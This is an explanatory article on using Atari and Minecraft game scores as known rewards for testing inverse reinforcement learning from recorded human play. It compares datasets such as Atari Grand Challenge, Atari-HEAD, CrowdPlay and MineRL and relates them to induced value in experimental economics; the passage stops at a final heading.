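# Atari and Minecraft scores as known rewards for human demonstrations

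## How a game score can stand in for a known human reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that tries to infer what someone is aiming at from demonstrations, which are recordings of a person or program carrying out a task. An IRL method infers a reward function, a rule that gives each situation a number for how good it is. Researchers have tested such methods on recorded play of video games, including games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s, and Minecraft, in which players gather materials and build in a world made of blocks. Games suit these tests because the software keeps score. A researcher can hide the score, run the method on the recordings, and then compare the inferred reward function with the game's scoring rule.

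### The evaluation problem

Outside games, there is usually no known reward to compare an inferred one with. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, give the example of a non-expert who shows a robot a household chore by moving its arm. Suppose the chore is stacking plates, and the inferred reward depends on speed but not on noise. There is no record of what she cared about to check this against. Asking her would help a little, but people use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) mainly when a goal is hard to specify, so her answer is likely to be worst in the cases where the method is most needed.

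Checking that the demonstrator's behaviour is optimal under the inferred reward does not show that the reward is correct either. Brown and colleagues point out that a reward function of zero in every situation makes any behaviour optimal, so it would always pass this check. Testing an inferred reward therefore requires independent knowledge of what the demonstrator wanted.

### Reward, return and policy in one Atari game

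The field takes its vocabulary from a mathematical model called the Markov decision process. Kurin, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *The Atari Grand Challenge Dataset*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and a transition function. Ms. Pac-Man, one of the games they recorded, illustrates all four. The player steers a character through a maze, eating dots for points while ghosts give chase.

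A state is the situation at one moment, described by where the character and ghosts are and which dots remain. An action is a movement of the joystick. The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. The reward is the number of points the game awards at that step, which is ten for an ordinary dot and zero at most other steps. A policy, written $\pi(a|s)$, is a way of playing that gives the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$.

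A trajectory is the sequence of screens from one stretch of play, with or without the joystick movements. Its return is the sum of the rewards along it, and for a whole game that is the final score. To compare policies, researchers use the expected return, usually with a discount:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r_t\Big]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much later points count. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a ten-point dot a hundred steps away is worth about 3.7 points now. The game score is not discounted, so the target an agent (the program that learns to play) is trained on may differ slightly from the one researchers finally use to judge it.

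Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches by trial and error for a policy with a high return. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers a reward function from behaviour. Behavioural cloning trains a policy to copy the demonstrator's actions without using a reward. In this section, the known reward is the one the game gives, which the software records and the researcher hides from the method. The learned reward is the one the method infers.

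A demonstration is suboptimal if it earns less than the best achievable return under the known reward. Human play is nearly always suboptimal. Even the best of the Ms. Pac-Man games that Kurin and colleagues collected fell far short of the achievable score. Their games ended with scores between 10 and 29,311, and they cite an earlier, much smaller collection in which the best game reached 55,021.

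### Induced value

Experimental economists met a version of the evaluation problem decades earlier. Theories of markets predict prices from what goods are worth to buyers and sellers, but economists cannot observe those valuations directly. Vernon Smith proposed creating them instead. *Experimental economics* (Smith, 1976) starts from the premise that the decisions of suitably motivated people in a laboratory bear on theories of the wider economy. In his method, called induced value, the experimenter pays participants by a stated rule, which gives them a preference that the experimenter knows. Smith gave a fuller account of the methodology in a 1982 article, later reprinted as a book chapter, *Microeconomic Systems as an Experimental Science* (Smith, 1991).

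Cox and Sadiraj describe the standard case in *Incentives*. The experimenter tells a buyer that one unit of an abstract commodity has value $V$ and promises to pay her $V - P$ if she buys it at price $P$. If $V$ is five dollars and she pays three, she takes home two. The commodity does not exist, but she has reason to bargain as if it were worth exactly five dollars to her. Because the experimenter assigned every buyer's value and every seller's cost, he can calculate the largest total gain the market could produce and compare it with the money he paid out.

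The rule governs behaviour only under certain conditions. The first is that participants always prefer more pay to less, which Smith called nonsatiation. Smith (1980), in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, required utility, the subjective worth of money to the person, to rise with every increase in the reward. In the notation of Healy's teaching slides, *ExpEcon Methods*, $M(a)$ is the pay for action $a$ and $u$ is the person's utility for money. If $u$ always increases with pay, the action that maximises $u(M(a))$ is the same one that maximises $M(a)$, so the experimenter doesn't need to know the shape of $u$.

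Pay must also depend on what participants do, and they must understand how. Economists call this saliency. A fee for turning up is not salient, because participants get the same fee whatever they choose in the experiment.

The remaining condition is dominance, which means that pay must outweigh the participant's other motives. In *Expected Utility Theory and the Experimentalists*, Harrison (1994) writes this as $v_0 > v_a + \delta$, where $v_0$ is the pay for the choice the theory predicts, $v_a$ is the pay for an alternative, and $\delta$ is the subjective burden of making the predicted choice, such as the effort of thinking it through. If careful bidding earns 20 cents more than careless bidding but the extra thought feels like a 50-cent burden, a careless bid is only weak evidence against the theory. The other motives can also be positive. Rosch, Fooks and colleagues (2019) list a wish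 to please the experimenter, enjoyment of the activity and relief from boredom.

Harrison asked three groups of 20 participants to choose between gambles, for imaginary or real money, and counted the choices that broke expected utility theory, the standard economic model of decisions under risk. The rate was 35% with imaginary money, 15% with real money, and 5% with real money and a further control for attitudes to risk. The groups are small, and Harrison notes that the drop from 15% to 5% is not statistically significant. Results were more mixed in a review of 74 studies that Cox and Sadiraj cite, where incentives improved average performance in 22, had no effect in 28 and made it worse in 9. Unpaid people can evidently behave in an orderly and purposeful way, but a researcher cannot assume what their purpose is.

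### Points without pay

A game score has much in common with an induced value. The scoring rule is fixed in advance and is the same for every player. The score is salient, meaning that it depends on how the person plays. The software also records every point, just as an experimenter records every payment.

Game players are usually not paid. Smith considered a similar case in 1980, in which participants in an unpaid experiment may attach a "game value" to make-believe profits. He argued that this does no harm as long as the value keeps rising with the profit. By the same reasoning, a score can serve as a known reward without payment if players care about points and always want more of them. Smith cautioned that without real payment, results are more likely to vary with the experimenter, the group of people and the complexity of the task.

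The analogy is weakest on dominance. In a laboratory, experimenters try to pay participants enough to outweigh any enjoyment of the task, but enjoyment is commonly why people play a game. Kurin and colleagues say their data collection harnesses people's desire to play. A Ms. Pac-Man player may chase ghosts because it is funny or explore a corner of the maze out of curiosity, and no payment gives her a reason to return to the dots. Saliency is also less secure than it looks, because a newcomer has to discover the scoring rule while playing. Someone who has never learned that a power pill makes the ghosts edible cannot be responding to the points they are worth.

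Seeing other people's results can also change how much players value the score. Smith's market experiments normally kept each participant's earnings private, partly to remove the desire to come first. Kurin and colleagues' website instead showed each player two bars, one comparing her score with the best human result and the other with the score of a well-known game-playing program. Such bars probably make players care more about the score, but they could also lead a player to try less hard once she has beaten the program.

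Finally, a laboratory experimenter can change the payments and see whether behaviour changes in response. In two markets that Smith reported in 1980, he raised the values assigned to buyers between trading periods, and average prices rose. Researchers cannot do this with recordings, which were made under a single scoring rule, so they need other evidence of what the players wanted.

### The steps of the benchmark

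A test of IRL on recorded play, in its simplest form, goes like this:

1. Record people playing, along with the score. For every time step Kurin and colleagues saved the screen image, the player's action, the reward and the running total.
2. Hide the score from the method. As Kurin and colleagues note, IRL researchers can use their data by ignoring the reward information. On Atari this should include the digits that the game draws on the screen, or a method could simply learn to read them.
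3. Infer a reward function from the recordings.
4. Train a new agent by reinforcement learning, paying it the learned reward in place of the game's points.
5. Let the agent play, and measure it by the hidden score.

The natural comparisons at the last step are the scores of the people in the recordings and the random baseline, which is the score from pressing buttons at random. Kurin and colleagues put that baseline at about 211 points for Ms. Pac-Man.

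One reason to judge a learned reward function by an agent's score, rather than by comparing it directly with the known reward function, is that a learned reward has no natural units. A function that doubles every reward, giving 20 points for a dot instead of 10, leads to exactly the same play as the original, though none of its numbers match. The agent's score avoids this problem, but it tests the reward function only through the play that function produces.

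Many of the methods of interest receive partial information about the score. In score-ranked learning, the researcher ranks the demonstrations from worst to best by final score and gives the method the ranking without the scores. Brown and colleagues stress that the method still has to infer why some games were better than others.

### Two assumptions

The benchmark measures how well a method infers human goals only if the players were trying to get a high score. Suppose a player mostly wanted to eat ghosts. A method that correctly inferred this would produce an agent that hunts ghosts and neglects dots, and it might score badly, while a method that missed her goal and happened to favour dots could score higher.

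The assumption that the demonstrator is pursuing the known reward is easy to overlook because many experiments guarantee it by design. When Brown and colleagues tested their method on simulated walking robots, the demonstrator was a program they had trained on the true reward. They saved a copy after every five training steps and used the early copies, which walked badly, as suboptimal demonstrators. Even these copies had been trained on the known reward. Human players have no training record to show whether they were pursuing the game score.

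Researchers who use the benchmark also assume that an agent's high score means the learned reward is right. But a reward function that rewarded only staying alive might lead an agent to a respectable score in Ms. Pac-Man, because a character that survives keeps running over dots, even though the function doesn't reward eating them. Low scores are ambiguous too, since the reward may be sound and the training in step 4 may have failed. Researchers can rule out some alternative explanations by experiment. In Brown and colleagues' tests, walking robots received a standard penalty for excessive effort on top of the learned reward, so the team also trained robots on the penalty alone. These robots did not walk forward, and the team concluded that the learned reward was needed to make the robots do so.

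### Why poor play is the interesting case

Running the benchmark only on the best players could hide a weakness in most IRL methods. These methods look for a reward function under which the demonstrations are close to optimal. That assumption is nearly true of an expert, but when the player is ordinary, her mistakes become part of the inferred reward function. For example, the newcomer who does not know about power pills flees from every ghost. A method that treats her play as near-optimal will tend to find a reward function that rewards fleeing, and an agent trained on it will flee expertly and collect about as many points as she did. Maximum entropy IRL, a widely used variant, tolerates occasional lapses, but Brown and colleagues argue that its results remain tied to the demonstrator's performance. Behavioural cloning has the same limitation more directly, because it copies the demonstrator's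 actions.

To outperform the demonstrator, a method needs more information than the demonstrations alone. Brown and colleagues cite a 2008 proof by Syed and Schapire that a method can guarantee better-than-demonstrator performance if it already knows which features of a situation are good and which are bad. A ranking gives less information but is often easier to obtain. Given two games and the fact that one was better, a method must find a reward function whose total is higher for the better game. This rules out a function that is zero everywhere, because it gives both games the same total. If players consistently eat more dots in the better games, eating dots is plausibly worth rewarding, and an agent can then eat more of them than any player did. T-REX, the ranking method that Brown and colleagues introduced, aims for this kind of extrapolation, which means correctly valuing play that is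 better than any demonstration the method received.

Suboptimal human play also makes it easier to tell whether an agent has learned the goal or only copied the play. An agent that scores as well as the people in the recordings may have done little more than copy them, since behavioural cloning can sometimes match their scores without learning what they were trying to achieve. A score far above the best recording is much harder to reach by copying.

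## Recorded human play on Atari: who played, for what, and what was saved

Several research teams have recorded people playing Atari games, along with their scores. The players were volunteers in a web browser, an expert, four amateurs in front of an eye tracker, and online workers playing for money. The teams also differed in what they asked the players to do and which recorded games they discarded. These choices affect how well the score represents what the players wanted.

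### Volunteers in a web browser

Kurin and colleagues put five games on a website where anyone could play them: Ms. Pac-Man; Space Invaders, in which the player shoots at descending rows of aliens; Q\*bert, in which a character hops around a pyramid changing the colour of its cubes; Video Pinball; and Montezuma's Revenge, in which an explorer hunts for keys and treasure in an underground maze.

The site ran an emulator, a program that imitates the old console, in the player's browser and stored only the player's inputs. The emulator is deterministic, so the same inputs from the same starting point always produce the same game. The team could therefore replay the inputs later to recover every screen, every reward and the running score without having sent video over the internet.

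The Atari Grand Challenge dataset holds 2,367 games, or about 9.7 million frames and 45 hours of play. That is 60 frames a second, the console's normal speed. The games average a little over a minute each, which suggests that many players lost quickly or left early.

Skill varied widely, with scores in Ms. Pac-Man ranging from 10 to 29,311 points. The best scores were 3,355 in Space Invaders and 27,900 in Montezuma's Revenge. Researchers can therefore get quite different "human demonstrations" from this collection depending on which games they pick. For example, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) used five Space Invaders games averaging 1,801 points and ten Q\*bert games averaging 17,340. It described the players as adept, which is fair for those fifteen games but not for the whole collection.

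The volunteers played without pay. Their incentives were the game and the two progress bars. The program in the second bar was DQN (deep Q-network), which had learned to play Atari games by trial and error. Both bars measured points, so players could at least see which quantity the researchers cared about.

### Abandoned games and missing zeros

The site saved a game even if the player closed the browser tab partway through. This preserved more data and avoided limiting the collection to players patient enough to finish, but it also means that a low final score doesn't always indicate poor play. A skilled Ms. Pac-Man player might clear half the first maze and then leave to answer her phone. Her recording would end with a few hundred points, the same total as a beginner who lost every life, even though she may have scored more points per minute than anyone else in the collection.

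This matters most to anyone who ranks the recordings. A method given her game as an example of bad play may treat something she did as undesirable, when all she did was stop playing. Comparing stretches of equal length would reduce the problem, but would also discard the information that surviving longer is usually good.

Kurin and colleagues also removed every game with a score of zero. Many of these presumably came from people who opened the page and never touched the keys, and those recordings contain no evidence about anyone's goals. Others would have come from players who tried and failed, especially in Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must get past several hazards to reach the first key and its 100 points. A beginner can try for several minutes and score nothing. Removing these failed attempts raises the average score and takes out some of the clearest examples of what not to do.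 It also means that the team used the known reward to decide which behaviour a learning method would see.

### Copying everyone or only the best

When recorded games vary in quality, training only on the best ones gives a researcher better data but less of it. Kurin and colleagues tested this tradeoff by training networks to imitate the players on four versions of their dataset: all the recordings, and the top 50%, 25% and 5% by final score. The collection has about 470 recordings per game title on average, so the strictest filter leaves roughly two dozen per title. It removes a smaller share of the frames than of the recordings, because high-scoring games tend to last longer.

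The agents played badly. In figures later quoted by the team behind another dataset, Atari-HEAD, their mean scores were 418 in Ms. Pac-Man and 36 in Montezuma's Revenge. The Ms. Pac-Man agent earned about twice the random baseline of 211, and about 1.4% of what the best volunteer had scored. Since the first key is worth 100 points, a mean of 36 implies that the Montezuma's Revenge agent earned nothing in most of its games. In Space Invaders the figure was 144, close to what an agent gets by pressing buttons at random. (The Atari-HEAD appendix lists this last number under Seaquest, a submarine game that Kurin and colleagues did not record.)

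Weak players are only one possible cause of a cloned policy's poor play, because the policy's own small mistakes also compound. If it turns a corner slightly late, it reaches a screen that does not appear in the recordings, chooses worse there, and drifts further from the recorded play. Filtering the recordings by score does not prevent this, and may make unfamiliar screens more common by shrinking the dataset.

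Filtering also gives the learning method some information about the hidden score. Keeping only the top 5% of games marks them as good, which is a crude form of ranking. A cloning method trains on only those games, while score-ranked learning can also use the contrast between good games and bad ones.

### Expert recordings

*Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester et al., 2018) used a smaller set of recordings by an expert to speed up reinforcement learning. The expert's best score in Ms. Pac-Man was 55,021, nearly twice the best volunteer score. The expert's best scores in other games were 34,900 in Montezuma's Revenge, 101,120 in Seaquest, 99,320 in H.E.R.O. and 79 in Breakout.

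These recordings contain fewer gross errors than the volunteers' games, and there is less doubt that the player understood the rules. But they are less useful for studying how ordinary people fall short of their goals, and a set made by one expert also reflects that person's habits. If the expert always clears a maze in the same order, the data don't show whether the order affects the score or is only a preference.

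### Playing at a third of the speed

Zhang, Walshe and colleagues (2020), in *Atari-HEAD* (Atari Human Eye-Tracking and Demonstration), tried to get good play from amateurs by changing the game's speed. Four amateurs who knew the games played 20 titles for a total of 117 hours. The team recorded about 7.9 million actions and 329 million measurements of where the players were looking.

The players sat in a laboratory in front of an eye tracker that took 1,000 readings a second. They played in 15-minute trials and had to rest for at least 15 minutes after each one. The team restarted the game for each of these trials. For every game, one player also had a long trial, which continued until the game ended or two hours had passed.

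Unusually, the game stopped at each frame until the player pressed a key, a method the team called semi-frame-by-frame play. If the player held the key down, the game ran at 20 frames a second, a third of its normal speed. The totals give an average of about 19 frames per second of recorded play, which suggests that players mostly held keys down and paused only at difficult moments.

Zhang and colleagues had three reasons for the change. The first is that human reaction time makes full-speed recordings misleading for cloning. A person needs roughly 250 to 300 milliseconds to react to something on the screen, while a game at normal speed advances 15 to 18 frames. In the team's Breakout example, the player should move the paddle left at once but does so 17 frames later, after the ball has gone past. The recording pairs "left" with the later screen, so a network trained on it learns to move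 left too late. Any recording made at full speed has this fault, including the volunteers' games and the expert's. It does not harm an IRL method that uses only the screens and not the actions.

The second reason is that players at full speed miss things. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, one player was looking at a red car about a fifth of a second before a pink car hit the chicken, which left her no time to move her eyes. The third reason is that hard decisions take longer. In Frostbite, a game of jumping between ice floes, a player needed 217 milliseconds for a simple choice and 1,158 for a complicated one that required looking at several parts of the screen. Those pauses are also data, since they mark the choices the player found difficult.

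### What slow play does to the scores

In Ms. Pac-Man, the amateurs averaged 28,031 points in their 15-minute trials, almost as many as the best volunteer on Kurin and colleagues' website. The long trial reached 93,721 points. In 8 of the 20 games, the long-trial scores were comparable to or better than the world records Zhang and colleagues looked up.

Speed is probably the main reason, but the team did not have the same people play at both speeds, so the comparison does not isolate its effect. These players also knew the games and took regular breaks, and researchers ran their sessions. The volunteers may have had none of these advantages.

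Playing at a slower speed can also lower scores. Fifteen minutes at 20 frames a second is 18,000 frames, or only five minutes of play at normal speed. In games where points accumulate steadily, this limits the score however well the person plays. In the racing game Enduro, the amateurs averaged 336 points, against 861 in an earlier test at full speed, but they reached 4,886 in their long trial. Hester's expert, playing at full speed, beat the amateurs' best 15-minute score in 7 of the 14 games for which both figures exist, but scored lower than their long trials in all 14.

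A 15-minute score from this dataset is therefore not comparable with the score of a finished game, and researchers who rank the trials need to know which kind they have. The data's download page, *Atari-HEAD* (Zhang, Walshe and colleagues, 2019), lists the number of games completed in each trial and whether the trial started afresh or continued an earlier one. Some trials lack a running score, but every frame includes its immediate reward, so researchers can add up the rewards to get the return.

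### Slow hands and different goals

A person may play suboptimally because she doesn't know the rules, wants something other than points, or sees the right move but is too slow to make it. When the game runs at full speed, these three causes look alike in the recording. A Freeway player whose chicken is hit by a car didn't want the collision, but a method that treats her play as near-optimal still has to account for it.

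Slowing the game removes much of the third cause, so the errors that remain are more likely to come from poor planning, ignorance or a different goal. Slow play is therefore better evidence of what someone is aiming at. A low score at full speed is little evidence of motives, because the same player with the same goals would earn fewer points in a faster game.

Slow play can be too good for testing whether a method surpasses its demonstrators. In Breakout and in Asterix, a game of collecting objects while dodging others, players reached the maximum score in the long trials, so no agent could do better. The 15-minute trials leave plenty of room for improvement, with a Breakout average of about 440 out of a possible 864.

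Zhang and colleagues describe the decisions in their Atari-HEAD data as near-optimal. *GABRIL* (2025), a study of imitation learning that uses eye tracking, reports that behavioural cloning on Atari-HEAD gave low scores in preliminary experiments, and suggests that the players may not have been very good.

Cloning scores are poor evidence for that conclusion, because an agent can score far below the skilled players it copies. Zhang and colleagues' cloned agent averaged 1.3 points in Breakout, where the players had averaged 440. In Ms. Pac-Man their agent averaged 1,168, about 4% of the players' average but more than agents trained on earlier datasets, which had scored 692 with Hester's recordings and 418 with Kurin's. The team credits the size and quality of its data, but the earlier figures came from other teams' experiments, so the training may also have differed.

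*GABRIL* responded with new recordings of 15 Atari games, totaling 1,160 minutes at 10 to 20 frames a second. It discarded any playthrough in which the player was distracted or played poorly, and kept only play that beat the best reinforcement-learning agents. This selection is sensible for imitation but wrong for testing whether a method can infer goals from flawed play, because it removes the flawed play.

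### Where the players looked

The eye tracking in Atari-HEAD gives a second source of evidence about what a player was trying to do. An action such as "left" is ambiguous when a dot, a ghost and a power pill are all to the left. If the player was looking at the dot, that is evidence that she was going for it. Zhang and colleagues trained one network to predict where a player would look and used its predictions to guide a second network that copied the player's actions. This guidance improved the second network's score in 19 of the 20 games. The average improvement across all 20 was 115%, or a little over 60% without Breakout, where the score rose from 1.3 to 16.1.

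Ms. Pac-Man players look at ghosts both when they want to eat them and when they want to get away, so looking at something doesn't prove that a player wants it.

Zhang and colleagues mention no payment for points and no instructions to the players about what to aim for. But they judge the quality of play by the final score, and the download page labels the long trials as high-score recordings, so the players probably knew that points mattered. Since they were familiar with the games, they probably also knew how to earn points. With only four players, though, one who liked to take risks for fun could affect a substantial part of the data for a game, far more than in a collection from hundreds of volunteers.

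### Paying people to play in a particular way

Neither the volunteers nor the four amateurs had an induced value in the economist's sense. In Atari research, Gerstgrasser, Trivedi and Parkes (2022) came closest with CrowdPlay, a system for recording demonstrations from large numbers of people online. They used it to collect over 300 hours of Atari play. Some of the participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), where people do small online tasks for money.

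Much of the collection is ordinary play. Some recordings have two players in the same game, either two people or a person and a program. These include a version of Space Invaders that the team altered to make the players cooperate. The most useful recordings for testing IRL are of participants who were told to behave in a certain way. Some had to keep their character on the left side of the screen and others on the right (Farama Foundation, *CrowdPlay Usage Scenarios*). The foundation, a non-profit that maintains reinforcement learning software and hosts the project, recommends these recordings as test cases for IRL.

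They are attractive because the researcher knows an aim that differs from the score. The instruction to stay on the left amounts to a reward function of its own:

$$r_t=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the character is in the left half of the screen at step } t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A working IRL method should recover something like this from the left-hand games and the reverse from the right-hand ones. Judging the method by game score could be misleading, because in Space Invaders aliens on the right are worth as many points as aliens on the left. An agent that had correctly learned to stay on one side might well score less than one that had not learned the instruction and chased points everywhere. Participants may also have wanted points, in which case the correct answer is a mixture of the two rewards in unknown proportions.

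Researchers can also check whether people followed their instructions. According to Farama Foundation's *Using the CrowdPlay Dataset Engine*, each recording includes the task, where the participant came from, the score, the time spent actively playing, and the console's memory at every frame. The memory includes the character's position, so a researcher can count how long each participant stayed on the correct side. In two-player games, a program could take over if one person lost the connection. The recording marks the frames the program played, which anyone studying human goals has to remove first.

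### How the payment rule works

CrowdPlay lets a researcher base bonuses on almost anything that happens in the game. She writes a short function that the software runs at every step. It takes the player's action, the screen, the reward and the state of the emulator, and returns a number, such as the points so far or the seconds spent on the left. According to Farama Foundation's *Environment Configuration*, she can show the player that number as feedback, require a minimum value to complete the task, and use it to calculate an MTurk worker's bonus, in amounts she chooses.

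The foundation illustrates this with a Space Invaders task that requires ten minutes of active play and 1,000 points. These numbers are a template, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues' participants did not necessarily play under them, but they show why the exact form of a rule matters. A minimum of 1,000 points meets Smith's condition that people always want more only until the worker reaches it, because she then has no financial reason to score higher. If her ten minutes are not yet up, it is easiest for her to just keep the game going, and her recording would then show someone pursuing points for a while and afterwards only waiting for the time to run out.

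A bonus that keeps growing with the score would avoid this. If a worker earned one cent for every 50 points, for example, her pay would keep rising however well she did, and the game's score would be her known reward in nearly the same sense as the values in a laboratory market. The bonus would still have to be large enough to outweigh her other motives, which may include finishing quickly to get to the next task.

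The CrowdPlay software handles saliency, the requirement that pay must visibly depend on what people do, better than the other collections. Farama Foundation's *CrowdPlay Features* lists a display that shows paid players their progress and estimated payment as they play. Participants can also see afterwards how they did compared with others, but this, like the volunteers' progress bars, may make them care more about winning than about the money. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also studied incentives in their own right, which none of the other teams did.

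CrowdPlay, Gerstgrasser and colleagues' project, no longer receives updates or support because it was not widely used, according to a notice dated 10 September 2025 in its code repository. The recordings are still available through PyPI, the main public index of Python software, as a download of about 15 GB titled *The CrowdPlay Atari Dataset*.

### Asking the players

None of these collections includes players' own accounts of their goals, which are the simplest evidence of what those goals were. Jarma Montoya, Manca and colleagues (2026) have begun to record such accounts in *Atari Games Challenge*. They had 19 people play three Atari games and collected questionnaires and bodily measurements along with the record of play. They also used cued-retrospective think-aloud, in which participants are reminded of what happened in the game and describe what they were thinking at the time. The study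 is a small pilot on how difficult players find a game, and people don't always remember their reasons accurately. Still, the data are public, and an IRL researcher could use recordings of this kind to compare an inferred goal with the player's own account instead of the score.

The table compares the main collections. Ms. Pac-Man serves as the common yardstick for scores where figures exist.

| Collection | Players and method | Instructions and incentives | Scores | Size | Availability |
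|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Grand Challenge, Kurin and colleagues | Volunteers of all levels, in a browser at full speed | Unpaid; progress bars against the best human and DQN | Ms. Pac-Man: 10 to 29,311 | 2,367 games, 45 hours, 5 titles | Public |
| Hester and colleagues | Expert, at full speed | No details in the later comparisons | Ms. Pac-Man: best game 55,021 | Much smaller than Kurin's | No public release mentioned in the later comparisons |
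| Atari-HEAD, Zhang and colleagues | 4 amateurs familiar with the games, at a third of normal speed or slower, with eye tracking | No pay for points or stated aim reported | Ms. Pac-Man: average 28,031 in 15 minutes; 93,721 in the long trial | 117 hours, 20 titles | Public, 8.7 GB |
| CrowdPlay, Gerstgrasser and colleagues | Online participants, some from MTurk | Ordinary play or a specified behaviour; software supports bonuses and minimum requirements | Saved for each game | Over 300 hours | Public, about 15 GB; no further support |
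| *GABRIL* | Players with eye tracking, at 10 to 20 frames a second | Told to look only at the screen | Only games that beat the best learning agents | 1,160 minutes, 15 titles | Released by its makers |

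## Recorded human play in Minecraft and the rewards attached to it

Unlike Atari games, ordinary Minecraft has no score. A player starts with no items in a randomly generated world and does as she likes. She might dig for ore, build a castle or walk until she finds the sea. The game tracks her health and what she carries, but not how well she is doing. Guss, Houghton and colleagues (2019) write in *MineRL* that Minecraft has no single definable objective and that players develop their own.

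Researchers who want a known reward therefore have to make one. They choose events that the software can detect, such as picking up a log, and attach a number to each. In one common scheme an item counts only the first time, so the return of a trajectory $\tau$ is

$$R(\tau)=\sum_{m} w_m\,\mathbf{1}[\text{the player obtains item } m \text{ at least once in } \tau]$$

where $w_m$ is the number attached to item $m$, and the bracketed term is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise.

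This reward is known exactly, but a researcher chose it, not the player. Suppose someone spends an hour building a cabin and picks up wood, stone and a little iron along the way. A reward for progress towards a diamond would give her a middling return, and a method that ranks recordings by return would treat hers as a mediocre attempt to get a diamond. An Atari player may also ignore the score, but she can see it. The cabin builder may not know the reward exists, because a researcher can write it years after she stopped playing. Her return is evidence about her goal only if getting a diamond was her task when she played.

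### How MineRL recorded play

The MineRL team ran a public Minecraft server. Players found it on ordinary server lists, gave consent on a website and installed a plugin that saved every message between their computer and the server. Like the inputs stored by Kurin and colleagues' Atari site, these messages made it possible to reconstruct the play afterwards. The team could also render the same game again with different lighting or textures.

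The dataset contains over 60 million state-action pairs from 1,002 player sessions. At 20 pairs per second, 60 million would come to about 830 hours, though the team says only that it has more than 500. Each state includes the player's view, inventory, and the items just collected. The software also adds timestamped rewards, the number of deaths, and markers for events such as completing a house-like structure. The full release came in two resolutions, at 130 and 734 GB. A later backup, *MineRL 2019 Datasets* (2024), preserves parts of it in 8.6 GB.

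Players chose a task when they joined. In Navigate they had to reach a spot about 64 blocks away using a compass, and in Treechop they collected wood. In four others they had to obtain a particular item: an iron pickaxe, a diamond, cooked meat or a bed. The server paid them in-game currency in proportion to the reward they earned.

This payment is closer to Smith's induced value than anything the Atari volunteers received, because it rises with the reward. Its weakness is dominance, since the currency is only useful on the server, and players who care little about what it buys there have little reason to earn it. Letting players pick their own task probably helps, because someone who hates mining can skip the diamond task.

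Players could also choose Survival, the standard open-ended game. Guss and colleagues rewarded them only for time played, so as not to impose an artificial reward function. They suggest using these recordings to learn the reward functions that people follow in open play, which is the purpose of IRL. However, the Survival recordings have no known reward to check the learned one against.

Most of the recordings show skilled play. The team timed players with at least five years of experience, and a majority of the demonstrations fell within the range of those times. The dataset includes some beginners and intermediate players, but as with *GABRIL*'s selected Atari recordings, there are fewer flawed games for testing IRL.

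### One point per log

Treechop has the simplest reward. The player starts in a forest with an iron axe and earns one point for each log until she has 64, when the task ends. The median player collected all 64, so at least half of the recordings tie for first place when ranked by return, even though some players were much faster than others. A discounted return would separate them. An agent can't collect more than 64 logs either, so it can outdo a player who collected them all only by finishing faster.

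Cloning worked far better in Treechop than it had on Atari. A policy that Guss and colleagues cloned from expert recordings averaged 43.9 logs over its best 100 attempts, while agents trained by reinforcement learning collected between 2.6 and 4.2, about the same as random play (3.8). Treechop is therefore a weak test of IRL unless the comparison includes cloning.

*DIP-RL* (2023) used a version of Treechop much as the benchmark requires. It collected 25 human demonstrations, hid the log reward from its learning method, and then used that reward to evaluate the resulting agent. It compared this agent with behavioural cloning and with an agent that had access to the reward. Every attempt began in the same place in the same world and required only four logs. This keeps the experiment manageable, but the return can only be a whole number from zero to four, so a ranking by return has at most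 five levels.

### The value of a diamond

ObtainDiamond is a much longer task. The player begins with nothing and must make a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, a stone pickaxe to mine iron, and an iron pickaxe to mine a diamond. The dataset paper describes a reward of one point for the diamond alone. But *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (Guss, Codel and colleagues, 2019) lists a reward for every step on the way, and the software's documentation, MineRL's *General Information*, gives the same values. The player receives the reward for each item only once.

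| Item | Reward | Return so far |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 1 | 1 |
| Planks | 2 | 3 |
| Stick | 4 | 7 |
| Crafting table | 4 | 11 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 8 | 19 |
| Cobblestone | 16 | 35 |
| Furnace | 32 | 67 |
| Stone pickaxe | 32 | 99 |
| Iron ore | 64 | 163 |
| Iron ingot | 128 | 291 |
| Iron pickaxe | 256 | 547 |
| Diamond | 1,024 | 1,571 |

A player who stops at the iron pickaxe has a return of 547, and one who goes on to find a diamond has 1,571. The diamond accounts for 65% of that total, so anyone who finds one ranks above everyone who does not, however well the others played.

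Finding a diamond is partly luck. Diamonds exist in only a small part of the world, and iron is about 20 times as common. The competition also stopped each attempt after 15 minutes, while experienced players need about 20 minutes to get a diamond. Two equally good players could dig equally sensible tunnels, and if only one of them hit a diamond, she would finish with almost three times the other's return. For a method that learns from this ranking, the diamond itself may be the only difference between the two players' play.

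Average scores can mislead in a similar way. An agent that makes an iron pickaxe in every attempt but never finds a diamond averages 547. An agent that finds a diamond in 35% of its attempts and doesn't collect even a log in the rest averages 550.

Other researchers have assigned different rewards to the same items. Danijar Hafner's version of the task gives one point for each of the twelve milestones, according to the description reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. It also applies a small penalty for losing health and an equal reward for recovering it. The next table leaves out health and applies three reward rules to the same three players.

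| Player's last milestone | One point for the diamond | MineRL milestones | One point per milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone pickaxe, with furnace | 0 | 99 | 8 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0 | 547 | 11 |
| Diamond | 1 | 1,571 | 12 |

The order of the players hardly changes, apart from the tie in the first column, but the gaps between their scores do. The diamond is worth 65% of the return under MineRL's milestones and about 8% when every milestone is worth one point. This difference won't affect a method that receives only a ranking, but it matters a great deal for a final comparison of average scores.

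### When the reward pays for the wrong thing

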